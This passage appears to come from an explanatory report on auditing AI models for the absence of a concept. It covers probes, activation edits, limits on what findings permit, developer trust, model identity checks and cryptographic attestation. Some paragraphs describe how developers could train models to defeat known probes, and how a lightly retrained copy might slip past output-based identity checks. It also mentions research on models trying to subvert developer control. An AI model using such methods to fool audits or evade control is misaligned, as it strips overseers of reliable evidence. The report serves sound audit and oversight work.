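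Next, the auditor tests use by asking the model to judge whether passages are suitable for children and to continue them. Shifting the activations from explicit towards neutral writing changes 2 per cent of the judgements, as do random edits of the same size. The same kind of edit for graphic violence changes 19 per cent. The continuations show the same pattern. These results support the claim that the model doesn't use the category of explicit writing on these two tasks.

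From this evidence, an auditor could report, "In this version of the model, our probes detected explicit sexual writing at most 3 points better than they did in models trained without such writing. The same method detected graphic violence, and it detected explicit writing in a model trained to refuse it. On two tasks, we found no sign that the model uses the category. We relied on the developer's account of how it trained the comparison models."

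The auditor can't conclude from this that the model has no concept of sexual content. A small amount of leaked text may have taught the model something too weak to exceed the 3-point margin, or something the probes can't detect. The audited model and the reference models would also look alike if both filters missed the same material. To address that, the developer could train another model on a small, known amount of the material and see whether the probes detect it.

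Other evidence would permit other wordings.

| Evidence | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of prompting produced nothing explicit | "Our prompts did not bring out explicit writing" | "The model does not know about it" |
| A probe scored near chance, with no positive control | "This probe did not detect the concept" | "The concept is absent" |
| A probe scored well above chance, with no reference model | "This probe can decode the concept" | "The filter failed" |
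| A probe scored well above the reference models | "The model represents the category more clearly than models trained without it" | "The model can write explicit text" |
| Edits did not change behaviour | "We found no use of the concept on these tasks" | "The model lacks the concept" |
| A search of the training text found nothing | "The text contained no passage matching our search" | "The model never encountered the concept" |

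Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and the conditions under which it holds, and that a finding lapse when a key assumption fails. This matters especially for open weights, since anyone can train a downloaded copy on the missing material. The finding in this example covers only the file the auditor tested.

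### Reliance on the developer

An auditor can compute an open-weight model's activations without help. With a closed model, the developer usually supplies them, and the auditor has to trust that they come from the model the public uses. Simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues suggest that access to several layers makes a false response easier to detect, but they used tiny classifiers that take only five numbers as input.

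*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a model's identity from its outputs. The tester asks for obscure facts that the genuine model answers the same way every time, even if wrongly, and counts how often a suspect service answers differently. In tests on 16 commercial models, this caught all 155 substitutions of another model in the same or a lower price range, with no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine models. An auditor could use it to check whether the public service runs the same model as the version supplied for the audit. But it might miss a copy of that model with a little extra training to hide one concept, because the copy might still give the same answers.

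A developer can also train a model to defeat a known probe; one of Dingeto's models is an example. Braun warns that probing for exposure would fail if a developer were determined to hide it, because removing a linear signal can leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged. The auditor should keep the test passages and probe designs private until the developer has finalised the model, and should compare that model with earlier checkpoints.

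Some companies now give outsiders more of this material. In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, Anthropic says it has started giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It says it can't publish some training information because competitors or malicious users might exploit it. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme with METR and three other organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that include access to checkpoints and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. One of the organisations, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

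Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part as six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In an audit for a missing concept, the confidential evidence could include how the filter works and how much text it missed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports safety researchers' criticism that the programme falls far short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

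Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance by how much an auditor has to take on trust. The auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

Cryptography could reduce this dependence for training records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records of the data, code and settings behind a model, tied to the exact file that a user downloads. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later have calculations run on the committed material, such as having a classifier count explicit passages without reading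 the data themselves. Such proofs still require far more computation for training than for running a finished model.

The developer chooses the training data, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out about a related scheme for proving that training protected people's privacy. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a website that verifies a training run and compares digital fingerprints of its data with those of known collections. A match shows that the model trained on that text. But changing even one word gives a passage a new fingerprint, so finding no match doesn't show that the model never trained on text about the concept.
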